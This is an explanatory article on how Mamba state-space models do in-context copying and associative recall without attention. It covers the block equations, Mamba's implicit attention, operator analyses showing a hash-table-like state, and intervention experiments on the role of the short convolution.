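# How Mamba copies and recalls from its context without attention

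## What is in-context copying, and which parts of Mamba could do it?

Gu and Dao (2023) proposed Mamba, a neural-network architecture for text and other sequences, as an alternative to the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Both kinds of model read a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A Transformer keeps a growing record of every token so far and uses an operation called attention to compare the current token with all of them. A Mamba layer instead keeps one matrix of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token.

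In-context copying means predicting a token because of something earlier in the same text, as opposed to something learned in training. Its simplest form is induction: if B came after A earlier in the context, then B is the prediction when A turns up again. Take the sequence

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The right continuation is 3, because 3 followed C the last time. The model can't learn this pairing from training on other sequences, since another sequence might pair C with 8. When the second C arrives, a Transformer still has the first C and its 3 stored, while a Mamba layer has only what its state retains of them.

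That trace can be enough to solve an induction task over very long sequences. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 1,048,576 tokens, where it still answered perfectly. None of the other architectures they tried stayed accurate beyond twice the training length, though memory limits stopped them testing the attention models past 16,384 tokens. The vocabulary had only 16 tokens, so the result shows that Mamba can keep an association for a very long time, but it is much weaker evidence that Mamba can keep many at once. It also doesn't show how the layer keeps the association.

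### How a Transformer does induction

The Transformer's method is a natural comparison because researchers worked it out earlier and in some detail. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to it. The match between the query and each key sets that position's weight, and the head returns the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it makes that following token more likely as the output.

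An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. If the positions in the example are numbered from 1 to 9, the first C is at position 3, its value, 3, is at position 4, and the final C is at position 9. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it. Position 4 then holds both the token 3 and the information that the preceding token was C. At position 9, the induction head forms a query from C, matches it to that information at position 4, and copies the 3.

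One attention layer can't do this. All heads in a layer read the same input at the same time, and in the first layer position 4 contains the token 3 and nothing about C. A head at position 9 could find the other C by matching content, but position 3 has only a C to copy. The tag has to be at position 4 before a head can match on it, so the process takes two layers. Olsson and colleagues report that their earlier work found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one.

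The same rule repeats whole passages because each copied token becomes the next query. Olsson and colleagues have causal evidence for small attention-only models, where knocking out the induction heads at test time greatly reduces the benefit the model gets from context. Their evidence for large models is mainly correlational, so it is less certain how much of those models' behaviour the rule explains.

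The circuit first links the key C to the value 3, then retrieves the 3 when C appears again. Mamba has no attention heads for either step, but it has a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, which could substitute for the previous-token head, and a state that it can address by content.

### Associative recall as a test

Induction is hard to measure cleanly on ordinary text, so most of the experiments use a synthetic task called associative recall (AR). The context lists key-value pairs, then one key appears again, and the model must give its value. For example, given the pairs A-2, C-3, F-9 and D-1 and the query C, the correct answer is 3. A sequence with $N_f$ pairs has $2N_f + 1$ tokens, so this one has nine.

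In multi-query associative recall (MQAR), a model must recall several values in one sequence. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) introduced the task in *Zoology* to explain why attention-free models solved the existing associative recall tests perfectly but did worse than attention models at recall in real text. They trained 17 language models, some with attention and some built from gated convolutions (filters that run along the text, combined with element-wise multiplication). On a large text corpus, the attention-free models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was up to 2.1 points higher. On average, 82% of that gap came from tokens that completed a pair of words already seen in the context, though such tokens made up only 6.4% of the text.

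They explained that the tests were too easy, with only one query, always in the same place, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many look-ups at varying distances, from a vocabulary larger than the model's width. In MQAR, as Arora and colleagues define it, any token that has occurred before counts as a query, and the target is the token that followed it earlier. For example, a sequence might contain A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, followed by the queries A, C, F, E and B, whose answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

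Later versions are somewhat more structured. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) reserve half the vocabulary for keys and half for values, use each key in only one pair, scatter the queries among random padding tokens, and score the model only at the queries. Separating keys from values makes the task cleaner than induction, which matters for interpreting the results. In the example, the eight tokens before the query form seven adjacent pairs, but only four are facts; the others, such as 2-C, result only from the order in which the facts appear. Ordinary text doesn't mark which tokens are keys and which are values, but a model trained on AR can learn that letters are keys and digits are values, and store only the pairs it will need.

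### Inside a Mamba block

A Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks. Each block takes in a vector $u_t$ of width $D$ at every position $t$, and adds its result back to the running representation at that position. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the computation is:

$$x_t = W_x u_t, \qquad z_t = W_z u_t$$

$$\hat{x}_t^d = \mathrm{SiLU}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k^d\, x_{t-k}^d\Big)$$

$$B_t = S_B \hat{x}_t, \qquad C_t = S_C \hat{x}_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(S_\Delta \hat{x}_t)$$

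$$h_t^d = A_t^d \odot h_{t-1}^d + \Delta_t^d\, \hat{x}_t^d\, B_t, \qquad A_t^d = \exp(\Delta_t^d A^d)$$

$$y_t^d = h_t^d \cdot C_t, \qquad \mathrm{out}_t = W_o\,\big(y_t \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)\big)$$

The superscript $d$ picks out one channel, that is, one coordinate of the widened vector, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry.

**Input projection.** Two matrices turn $u_t$ into $x_t$ and $z_t$, each of width $D_{in} = 2D$ in Gu and Dao's experiments. They act on one position at a time. In the first block, $u_t$ represents a single token, but in later blocks it may also contain information that earlier blocks moved from other positions.

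The **short convolution** turns each channel of $x$ into a weighted sum of its current value and its last few values, usually four positions in all. At position 4 the window covers 3, C, 2 and A, so the convolution can put the key and its value into the same vector. At position 9 it covers C, 1, D and 9. The 3 at position 4 is out of range, so the convolution alone can't answer the query. Its weights are also the same whatever the tokens are, so it can shift and blend values but can't pick out a token by content. It works on each channel separately, and the matrices before and after it do any mixing across channels.

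**SiLU** multiplies each number by its own sigmoid, a value between 0 and 1. It doesn't move information between positions or channels, but it makes the result a nonlinear combination of the tokens in the window.

**Write vector, read vector and step size.** The block uses $\hat{x}_t$ to compute $B_t$ and $C_t$, each with $N$ entries, and $\Delta_t$, with one entry per channel. All three can combine information across channels. None of them depends on the state, or on tokens outside the convolution's window, except through information that earlier blocks put into $u$.

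**State update.** The state $h_t$ is a matrix with $D_{in}$ rows and $N$ columns. In a model with $D = 64$ and $N = 16$, it has 2,048 numbers per layer however long the text is, which limits the number of pairs it can hold. The update shrinks the old state by the factor $A_t$ and adds the product of the current content $\hat{x}_t$ and the write vector $B_t$, so $B_t$ determines where in the state the content goes.

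The learned parameter $A$ is negative, so $A_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and the step size sets both retention and writing. Where $A = -1$, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and writes the new content with strength 0.01; a step size of 3 keeps about 5% and writes with strength 3. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case ($N = 1$, $A = -1$, $B = 1$) the update reduces to the gate of a classical recurrent network, $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, where $g_t$ depends on the input. (Their general formula for the write term is slightly longer than $\Delta_t B_t$; later analyses mostly use the short form given here.)

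The write term in the update depends on the current input and not on $h_{t-1}$, so a layer has no direct way to check whether C is already in the state and replace only that entry.

In the **read-out**, the block takes the dot product of each channel's row of the state with $C_t$. Every channel uses the same $C_t$, so one read returns a whole vector of content stored under that address. This is the only step in the block that can give position 9 access to the 3 from position 4.

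**Gate and output projection.** The gate multiplies each channel of the result by a number computed from $z_t$, which bypasses the convolution. It can suppress or amplify what the read-out returns but can't retrieve anything from an earlier position. The output projection is a matrix that then maps the result from width $D_{in}$ back to $D$.

So only the convolution and the state move information between tokens. Another of Gu and Dao's experiments suggests that the input-dependent update matters more than the gate. In selective copying, the model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler tokens. A Mamba block with an older state-space layer, whose parameters are the same for every token, reached 56.4% accuracy. With the input-dependent update it reached 99.8%, and with that update but no gate it reached 97.0%.

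Koren and colleagues show that these parts suffice for recall in principle. They strip a single layer of its gate, nonlinearities and decay, and represent every token by a vector with a single 1 in it. Their weights duplicate each token, and a convolution of width two delays one of the copies by a step, which gives

$$\hat{x}_t = \binom{\text{previous token}}{\text{current token}}$$

$B_t$ then extracts the previous token and $C_t$ the current one. At position 4, the layer writes the content (C, 3) under the address C. At position 9, it reads with the address C. Only the write from position 4 matches, because the other addresses are A, 2, 3, F, 9, D and 1. The output matrix then keeps the second half of the result, which is 3. One layer is enough here, where attention needed two, because the convolution tags each token with the previous one inside the same block.

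The construction requires a state whose $N$ equals the vocabulary size, far more than a practical model has. The proof establishes that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds anything like them.

### What changes in Mamba-2

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced a revised design, Mamba-2, which several later experiments use. Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels each. It uses one scalar decay rate per head at each token, so everything in a head fades at the same speed, whereas the original Mamba has a separate rate for each channel and each of the $N$ columns of the state.

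The other change is to the order of operations. The original Mamba computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and $\Delta_t$ from $\hat{x}_t$, after the convolution. Mamba-2 computes them from the block's input $u_t$, in parallel with $x_t$. Dao and Gu's equations for splitting a block across several processors apply the convolution only to $x$, but the released code also applies it to $B$ and $C$, in separate channels. This matters for recall because the filters on the $B$ channels can bring in the previous token while those on the $x$ channels leave the current token unchanged, so the key and value need not share a vector. It also lets experimenters disturb the convolution of $B$ without changing that of $x$.

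### The recurrence as a form of attention

The words "address" and "match" suggest attention, and the resemblance is exact in one sense. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unroll the recurrence. Starting from an empty state, each $h_t$ is the sum of all the writes so far, each one shrunk by every decay factor that came after it. Reading with $C_t$ then gives, for a single channel,

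$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,j}\,\hat{x}_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t \cdot \Big[\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} A_k\Big) \odot \Delta_j B_j\Big]$$

The output is a weighted sum over past positions, as in attention. $C_t$ acts as the query, $B_j$ (scaled by the step size) as the key, and $\hat{x}_j$ as the value. In the running example, the relevant weight is $\alpha_{9,4}$. It is large if $C_9$ points in the same direction as $B_4$ and the state decays little over the five tokens from F to the final C. If each of those tokens has a step size of 0.01, a column of the state with $A = -1$ keeps 95% of what was written at position 4, while one with $A = -16$ keeps 45%. In Mamba-2, the decay is a single number per head and factors out of the bracket, so the weight is the dot product of $C_t$ and $B_j$ times a scalar.

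These weights differ from those in ordinary attention. They can be negative and need not add up to one, because there is no softmax (the normalising step in a Transformer's attention). Each channel has its own set of weights, because $\Delta$ and $A$ vary between channels, although all channels share $B$ and $C$. The model never needs to compute the weights, since the sum is another way of writing what the recurrence already does.

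These weights don't directly show which tokens the model relies on, because $\hat{x}_j$ comes after the convolution. A high weight on position 4, for example, is a weight on a blend of 3, C, 2 and A. To account for this, Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, fold the convolution, the activation and the gate into one larger matrix, whose entries refer to the input positions of the whole block. They report that the resulting maps do better in interpretability tests on images and text than maps built from the state update alone.

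Even a complete matrix describes the computation for only one input. Its entries depend on the tokens, so we can't use it to work out what the output would have been if position 4 had held a 7. A large weight may also fall on content that the output matrix discards, or that another channel or a later block cancels. Ali and colleagues acknowledge the general problem by citing the earlier paper "Attention is not Explanation". *MambaLRP* (2024), which proposes a rival way of tracing predictions back to inputs, describes attention-based explanations as "often unreliable". The weights are a good source of hypotheses about where a pair is held, but finding out whether the model uses it there requires changing something and observing the effect.

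### Testing a mechanism by changing it

An interchange intervention replaces one internal activation with the value it takes on another input. For example, a trained model answers 3 on the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, and answers 7 when the 3 in the sequence is changed to 7. We save one activation from the second run, such as a block's output at position 4. We then rerun the original sequence, substitute the saved activation for the model's own, and let the rest of the computation continue. If the answer switches to 7, that activation carried the identity of the value, and later steps used it.

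The choice of second sequence determines what the experiment tests. Transplanting only the read vector at position 9 from A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 F tests whether $C_t$ acts as the query. If it does, the answer should change from 3 to 9. Transplanting the write vectors at positions 4 and 6 from A 2 F 3 C 9 D 1 C tests whether $B_t$ acts as the key. If it does, the state now holds 3 under F and 9 under C, and the model should answer 9. A specific wrong answer, predicted beforehand, is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy. Setting $B_4$ to zero would presumably also ruin recall, but so would many kinds of damage unrelated to keys.

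Negative results are harder to interpret. If the experimenter overwrites the convolution's output at position 4 and the answer stays at 3, the model may be using information from position 5, 6 or 7 instead, because the same convolution also carries information about the 3 to those positions.

A positive result can also be ambiguous, because one activation usually feeds several computations. In the original Mamba, $\hat{x}_4$ determines the write vector, the read vector, the step size and the content written, so replacing it changes all four. Path patching separates these effects by sending the changed activation along chosen routes only and the original along all others. Suppose we take $\hat{x}_4$ from A 2 G 3 F 9 D 1 C, where the convolution has blended the 3 with a G, and feed it only into the computation of $B_4$. If this route carries the key, the 3 is now stored under G, so the model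 should fail when the final token is C and answer 3 when it is G. If we instead feed the same $\hat{x}_4$ only into the content written, the model should still answer 3 when the final token is C, provided that the read-out ignores the key's half of the blend, as it does in Koren and colleagues' construction. Routes can also run between blocks, for instance from the output of one block to only the read vector of a later one.

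Both methods create combinations of activations that may never arise on a real input, such as a write vector computed from G next to content computed from C. A model could in principle respond to such a mixture in a way it never does in normal operation. The evidence for a mechanism is therefore stronger when the results of several different interventions, each with a different predicted answer, support it.

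## Do trained models store each value under its key?

Koren and colleagues chose the weights of their construction by hand. To find out whether training leads to the same solution, they trained a single layer on MQAR and examined its weights. Like the constructed layer, the trained layer is linear, with no gate, SiLU, decay or step size, and its convolution is two tokens wide.

The trained layer has fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so its token vectors have to overlap, and it can only approximate the version with $N$ equal to the vocabulary size $V$, where every token has its own direction. Koren and colleagues prove that recall still works with high probability if the vectors of different tokens are nearly perpendicular, because a query for C then matches the entry stored under C strongly and the other entries only slightly.

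### Why the matrices can't be compared one by one

Comparing each trained matrix with its hand-built counterpart would fail as a test even if training had found exactly the right circuit, because different matrices can implement the same circuit. Let $E$ be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and let $Q$ be any rotation. If we replace $E$ by $Q^\top E$ and the input projection $W_x$ by $W_x Q$, the two rotations cancel and the rest of the layer receives the same numbers as before. (The model also uses $E$ to turn its output into token scores, and a matching change to $W_o$ cancels the rotation there.) Rotating the write and read vectors together is also harmless, because it preserves their dot products. Training starts from random weights, and nothing steers it toward the hand-built version over the infinitely many equivalent ones.

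Koren and colleagues therefore look at products of matrices in which the rotations cancel. Let $x_t$ now be the token at position $t$, written as a vector with a single 1 in it, and let $\xi_t$ be the previous and current tokens stacked, so that it has $2V$ entries. Everything that happens before the state update is then one matrix:

$$\hat{E} = \big(\mathrm{diag}(w_1) W_x E \;\big|\; \mathrm{diag}(w_0) W_x E\big), \qquad \hat{x}_t = \hat{E}\,\xi_t, \qquad \xi_t = \binom{x_{t-1}}{x_t}$$

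where $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the convolution's weights on the previous and the current token. The write vector is $S_B\hat{E}\,\xi_\tau$, the read vector is $S_C\hat{E}\,\xi_t$, and the layer's output scores are

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} G_{vv}\,\xi_\tau\,\big(\xi_\tau^\top G_{kq}\,\xi_t\big), \qquad G_{vv} = E^\top W_o \hat{E}, \qquad G_{kq} = (S_B\hat{E})^\top (S_C\hat{E})$$

The bracket is a single number that measures how strongly the entry written at position $\tau$ matches the query at position $t$. $G_{kq}$ sets that number by comparing the two tokens at $\tau$ with the two tokens at $t$. $G_{vv}$ determines which token's score goes up as a result.

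The layer's parameters enter the formula only through $G_{vv}$ and $G_{kq}$, so two linear layers that share these operators give the same output on every sequence, even if their individual matrices differ. The two operators therefore describe the layer's behaviour on all inputs, unlike the implicit attention weights.

### Which token is matched and which is returned

In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, $\xi_4$ contains C and 3, and $\xi_9$ contains 1 and C. $G_{kq}$ could compare either token at position 4 with either token at position 9, so it has four blocks of size $V \times V$. If the layer has learned the hand-built circuit, the operators should be

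$$G_{kq} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{vv} \approx \big(0 \;\big|\; I\big)$$

The one non-zero block of $G_{kq}$ compares the previous token at the stored position with the current token at the query, which here means C with C. $G_{vv}$ ignores the C at position 4 and returns the 3. (This layout follows the definitions; the paper's own summary equation has $G_{kq}$ transposed.)

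Koren and colleagues report that the trained linear layer has almost exactly this block structure, with all the other blocks close to zero, and that the same structure recurs in models with different $D$ and $N$. They also apply the operators to an MQAR sequence. The content returned from each position is the token at that position, and its address is the previous token. The convolution has to supply this copy and shift, but its weights alone don't show the pattern because other matrices mix with them.

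The large blocks mostly confirm that the layer solved MQAR, because a linear layer of this kind can hardly solve it any other way. With a convolution two tokens wide, position 4 is the only place where C and 3 are in the same vector. Each term of the sum is a returned value multiplied by a match, so to give 3 when the query is C, the layer has to match on the C at position 4 and return the 3. The near-zero blocks are more informative. The layer only has to give the right token the highest score, so it could have solved the task with some stray matching, for instance between the 3 at position 4 and the C at position 9, but training removed nearly all of it.

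With the usual four-token convolution, C and 3 are also together in the windows at positions 5 and 6, so a standard Mamba could store the pair at a position where the dissected layer could not.

### How the layer separates keys from values

The non-zero blocks have more complicated patterns than the identity matrix. Koren and colleagues attribute this to the way MQAR divides the vocabulary into keys and values.

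The hand-built layer also stores pairs that aren't facts, such as C under the address 2. Because the vectors overlap, each of these useless entries adds a little noise to every read. This noise can be avoided by making the address vectors of all values perpendicular to those of all keys. Then the entry under 2 adds nothing when the query is C.

Two keys in a row need a different remedy. They occur in MQAR when the random padding token after a query is a key. The pair's address is a key, so later queries match it slightly, but its content is also a key. If the content vectors of keys are also perpendicular to those of values, that content adds nothing to the score of any value. Only a key followed by a value then affects the answer. Koren and colleagues read the patterns in the trained operators as evidence that the layer has learned this separation.

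They say the pairs that begin with a value are not written into the state at all. The operators are not enough to establish this, because an entry the layer never wrote and an entry no key can reach have the same effect on the output.

This filter depends only on the type of token, so it can't exclude a false fact that has the right form. If the query C is followed by the padding token 8, the layer stores 8 under C just as it earlier stored 3. Koren and colleagues counted about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs in the query section as having this form. These pairs add noise to the other queries, but they rarely make an answer wrong because the task queries each key only once. The filter would be much harder to apply to ordinary text, which has no fixed division into keys and values.

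### Turning the state back into a table

If the layer stores pairs as predicted, its state should contain a table with one column for each key and one row for each value. After the first eight tokens of the example, the table should have a 1 where each key's column meets its value's row (A and 2, C and 3, F and 9, D and 1) and zeros elsewhere.

Trained models do not store pairs this way. Each write adds the product of a content vector and an address vector, both of which have many non-zero entries, so one fact changes nearly every number in the state. Later facts are added to the same numbers. The state looks random when plotted as an image.

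Koren and colleagues recover the table with the layer's own weights:

1. They multiply the state on the right by $S_C\hat{E}$, whose columns are the read vectors for every possible token. This carries out every possible look-up at once and gives a vector of retrieved content for each.
2. They multiply the result on the left by $E^\top W_o$, which converts each retrieved vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
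3. They keep the half of the result that belongs to the current token at the query, since the other half belongs to the token before it.

The result is a $V \times V$ table that closely resembles the ideal one, with high values where the context contained facts. The same resemblance appears in models of several sizes. The state can be much smaller than the table. With $V = 128$, $D = 64$ and $N = 16$, the table has 16,384 cells and the state has 2,048 numbers.

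Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that computes a short code from each key and uses it to decide where to store the value. Here the code is the compressed address vector, which the layer computes the same way for storing and looking up. Unlike an ordinary hash table, which puts each entry in a particular slot, Mamba's state spreads every entry across all its numbers, so a clash between two keys adds noise to the answer.

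Column C of the recovered table is the set of scores the layer would produce if the next token were C. A linear layer that answers every query correctly must therefore have a readable table, so the inversion isn't independent of the accuracy figures. But it does show directly that a single state holds all the answers at once, spread across its entries, and that recovering them takes no extra training.

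That last point distinguishes the method from one that trains a separate decoder. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trained networks to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states of Mamba language models, and found much greater information loss for mathematical tokens, organisation names and non-standard English dialects. Unlike the inversion, such a decoder can be applied to a full model trained on text. But it may recover information that the model never uses, and recovering two tokens doesn't show that the state links them as a pair.

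### Which parts the layer can do without

Koren and colleagues also removed parts of a Mamba layer one after another to see when recall failed. The sequences had 64 tokens and 16 pairs, with a vocabulary of 128. The model had one layer with $D = 64$ and $N = 16$. They trained every version from scratch with five random seeds.

A Mamba layer without layer normalisation reached an accuracy of 1.00. Removing the decay, then the gate, then the SiLU, and then shortening the convolution from four tokens to two did not change this. Shortening the convolution to a single token, so that it could no longer mix neighbouring tokens, reduced accuracy to 0.06.

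That figure is close to 1/16, the score for picking at random among the 16 values in the context. Picking at random among all 64 values in the vocabulary would give less than 0.02. So the layer still stored which values had occurred, but not which key each belonged to. This fits the equations, because without the convolution the input at position 4 contains only the 3, so no write can tie it to C.

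Both models in this last comparison had only one layer and no gate, SiLU or decay. The convolution is necessary under those conditions, but a deeper or more complete model might have another way to bring C and 3 together. Each version in the earlier steps learned the task from scratch, so those steps show that a layer can learn to recall without a gate or decay, but a layer that has these parts may still use them.

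### What the step size and the gate might add

A layer could keep filler tokens out of its state by giving them a small step size. The gate can't do this because it acts after the state is read. The gate could suppress the output at positions that don't require an answer, but MQAR doesn't score those positions, so training does little to encourage such suppression.

Pairs that are no longer needed are harder to remove. Once the model has answered the query C, the pair C-3 only adds noise unless C is queried again. A large $\Delta_t$ would fade the pair, but it would also fade the other pairs in the same channels, because the decay factors don't depend on an entry's address. To delete only C-3, a layer would have to write the negative of its value at the same address, and an earlier layer would have to supply that value.

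Koren and colleagues gave each key several different values in turn and asked models for the latest. One-layer linear models did no better than guessing among the values stored for that key, so with two values they were right about half the time. The writes had evidently blended at a shared address. Deeper models with the same total state size solved the problem. The suggested explanation is that the first layer reads the old value and the second writes the difference between the new value and the old one, but Koren and colleagues do not dissect the two-layer models to confirm this. Their linear models also have no decay, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learned step size could favour the latest value within a single layer.

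*How does Mamba perform associative recall?*, an earlier workshop paper by Le Corre, Huang and Bietti (2025), does report forgetting. According to Koren and colleagues, it probes a simplified Mamba on MQAR with a small vocabulary and identifies write, read and forget behaviours. Writing and reading correspond naturally to storing a pair and looking it up in the linear layer. Forgetting has no counterpart there, since nothing in that layer's state fades. The summary by Koren and colleagues doesn't link the forgetting to fillers or spent pairs.

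Some measurements of step size and decay exist for models trained on text. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that, on periodic inputs, the average $\Delta_t$ in early layers is smaller when the pattern repeats more slowly. A smaller $\Delta_t$ would protect older content, but this correlation with the input's rhythm doesn't show that the step size shields stored pairs from fillers. A direct test would be to raise $\Delta_t$ at the fillers alone and check whether recall falls.

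*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that trained models reliably clear old content. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, three of the first eight heads in one layer still kept more than 99% of the first token's contribution after about 8,000 tokens, so those heads can't be using decay to remove pairs that are no longer needed. The paper concludes that the model hasn't learned to forget, and that it still works because 8,000 tokens typically don't overload its memory.

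There is even less evidence about the gate. Removing it from a small model did not hurt performance in Koren and colleagues' ablation and hurt it only a little in Gu and Dao's selective-copying test, but these results don't show what a gate learns to do when it is present. Theoretical work on how selective models learn to filter has so far addressed a somewhat different problem. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba’s Training Dynamics* (2026) analyses a one-layer model with input-dependent gating on sequences that mix class-relevant and irrelevant tokens, but the model has to learn to classify rather than to return a value stored under a key.

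### From the linear layer to a full Mamba

The operator analysis doesn't carry over directly to a full Mamba layer because SiLU acts on the convolution's output. The vector for the pair C, 3 is no longer the sum of a part from C and a part from 3, so the strength of a match can depend on the value as well as the key, and $G_{kq}$ and $G_{vv}$ no longer describe the layer. With a vocabulary of 128 and a convolution two tokens wide, one could instead list the address and content for all 16,384 possible pairs of tokens, but the usual four-token window would require about 268 million entries.

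Koren and colleagues trained one-layer linear and full models with many combinations of $D$ and $N$, and took the best result over several seeds to find out what each size could learn at all. Accuracy rose in a similar way in both kinds of model. One formula fits both if a constant representing interference from other facts is about half as large for the full model. They chose that value to fit the data. They take these results as a sign that both kinds of model compress keys and values in a similar, hash-like way, but leave a detailed investigation to future work.

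Similar accuracy is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Koren and colleagues also prove that any recurrent model with a fixed-size state needs a minimum amount of memory for a given number of facts, however it stores them. Two different mechanisms could therefore depend on model size in much the same way if both used their memory well. The smaller constant also suggests that the nonlinear parts help recall in a way that the linear analysis can't identify.

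Some evidence from a full model trained on text is more direct, though it concerns another task. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* examines how a model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with the right name. It finds evidence that the convolutions in layer 39 shift the names one position forward and that the layer's state stores them linearly. The circuit in the linear layer also relies mainly on a one-token shift and linear storage, but its shift joins a key to its value, which isn't necessary just to store a name.

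## Does the short convolution do the work of a previous-token head?

In the linear layer that Koren and colleagues analyzed, the convolution does the job of a previous-token head, but that layer has no other way to bring C and 3 together. In a standard Mamba with two layers, the first layer's state could instead, at least in principle, carry C forward to the 3, and the second layer could then store the pair.

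In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) investigated which route small trained models take. (This is Aryaman Arora, not Simran Arora, who led *Zoology*.) They trained two-layer Mambas, Transformers and several other attention-free models on associative recall, then used interchange interventions to trace where information about the key goes.

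### Restoring a corrupted key

Each sequence contained 32 key-value pairs, a divider token and one query. The vocabulary had 8,192 keys and values in total, and no token could be both. Every architecture trained on about 100,000 sequences, at five widths from 16 to 256 and a range of learning rates.

At width 256, attention gave the correct value a likelihood of 100%, Based gave it 98.9%, and Mamba gave it 90.3%. Based is an architecture that combines short convolutions with linear attention, a variant of attention that needs only a fixed-size state. Two older attention-free architectures, H3 and Hyena, did far worse, and Hyena answered 29.69% of the queries correctly at this width.

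To trace the key, Arora and colleagues corrupt it. Take A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C again, leaving out the divider. Changing the first C to G gives A 2 G 3 F 9 D 1 C, and nothing in the context now links the 3 to C. They run the corrupted sequence, restore one activation from the original run, and measure how much of the lost likelihood comes back:

$$\text{attribution} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

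Each $p$ is the likelihood of the correct answer, 3. A score of 1 means that restoring the activation fully repaired the damage, and a score of 0 means that it made no difference.

The most informative place to do this is the input to the second layer, which contains whatever the first layer has worked out. What a successful rescue means depends on the position:

- At position 4, the value, it means that the first layer has already attached C to the 3, as a previous-token head would.
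- At position 3, the key, it means that the first layer has left C where it was and the second layer does the whole look-up.
- At position 9, the query, it means that the first layer has already done the look-up. The final C was never corrupted, so the only thing missing from this position is the result.

Attention and Based models recovered the correct answer when the experimenters restored the value position, where nearly every trained attention model scored 100%. The best Mamba models recovered it only when the experimenters restored the query position. In weaker Mamba models, the score was split between the query and the key, so both layers seem to have contributed to the look-up. Arora and colleagues call this pattern direct retrieval because they find no sign of the pair at the value token before the look-up.

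### What an intervention between layers can't detect

The intervention only detects information that passes from one layer to the next. Its result therefore doesn't establish that Mamba keeps keys and values apart until the query arrives, which is what the name suggests. The hand-built layer of Koren and colleagues would give the same result, even though it stores C and 3 together at position 4. It stores the pair in its own state, and its output shows no trace of the pair until it returns the 3 at position 9.

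In the version of Based that Arora and colleagues tested, the first layer is a convolution and the second is linear attention. The convolution can bring C to the position of the 3, and the linear attention can then store the pair and look it up by content. Mamba has both operations inside one layer. If it does the same thing, the intervention will detect the pair at the value token in Based but miss it in Mamba, because only Based has a layer boundary between the two operations.

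Mamba's equations also make it hard to combine the pair only at the query. The output at position 9 is a weighted sum over past positions, so for the query C to select the 3, some $\hat{x}_j$ has to supply the 3 as content and C as part of the address. In a first layer with a four-token filter, that is possible only at positions 4, 5 and 6, where the window covers both tokens.

An earlier version of the paper examined only whole layers, because it is hard to intervene inside the optimised code that runs the state update. In the January 2026 revision, Arora and colleagues patched the output of the convolution inside the layer. In one of the ten trained Mambas that had learned the task, the convolution moved the key to its value, at position 4 in the example. In the other nine, it moved the key to the next key, the F at position 5.

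So the convolution does carry the key forward, but in most of these models it carries it two places, where a previous-token head would carry it one. The window at position 5 covers F, 3, C and 2, so the layer can still store C and 3 together. (Mamba models trained on text also write pairs at this later position.)

The experiment corrupts only the key, so it traces the C and not the 3. The equations give reason to think that the 3 joins the C at the same position. Presumably the key ends up in the write vector, as in the linear layer, but confirming that would require path patching.

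### Changing the width of the filter

If these models depend on the convolution to move the key, they should fail when its filter is too narrow to reach the previous token. Arora and colleagues trained Mambas with filters one to four tokens wide, and others with no convolution. Models with no convolution or a one-token filter, which can only rescale each channel, failed to learn the task, but accuracy jumped when the filter was two tokens wide.

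Koren and colleagues saw the same contrast in a single layer without a gate, SiLU or decay. The models here had two layers and all their usual parts, which gave them more ways to compensate for the missing convolution, but they still didn't learn to.

The jump at a width of two also shows that a model doesn't have to store its pairs at the next key. In the first layer, a two-token filter at position 5 covers only F and 3, so that layer can only join C and 3 at position 4. With wider filters, the first layer was more likely to do the look-up. This may be because the first layer needs a filter at least three tokens wide to store pairs at the next key, which is where most of the four-token models stored them. The sweep doesn't test this directly.

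Based similarly depends on its filter. It did much worse when the filter was narrower than two tokens, and when Arora and colleagues replaced it with a long convolution, whose filter can span the whole sequence. A long filter evidently can't replace a precise local shift, at least with the training these models had.

A short convolution isn't sufficient, however. Hyena has one that is three tokens wide and still performs badly. Besides moving a key next to its value, a model must keep 32 pairs and pick out the right one by content.

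### When the key and the value are not adjacent

Associative recall is an easy case for a convolution because the value always comes immediately after the key, so a layer can join every pair with the same one-token delay. In language, the distance between the two varies. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", which should continue with John. The first sentence could also begin "John had some chicken" or "John decided to have chicken", so a rule that always looks back the same number of words would fail.

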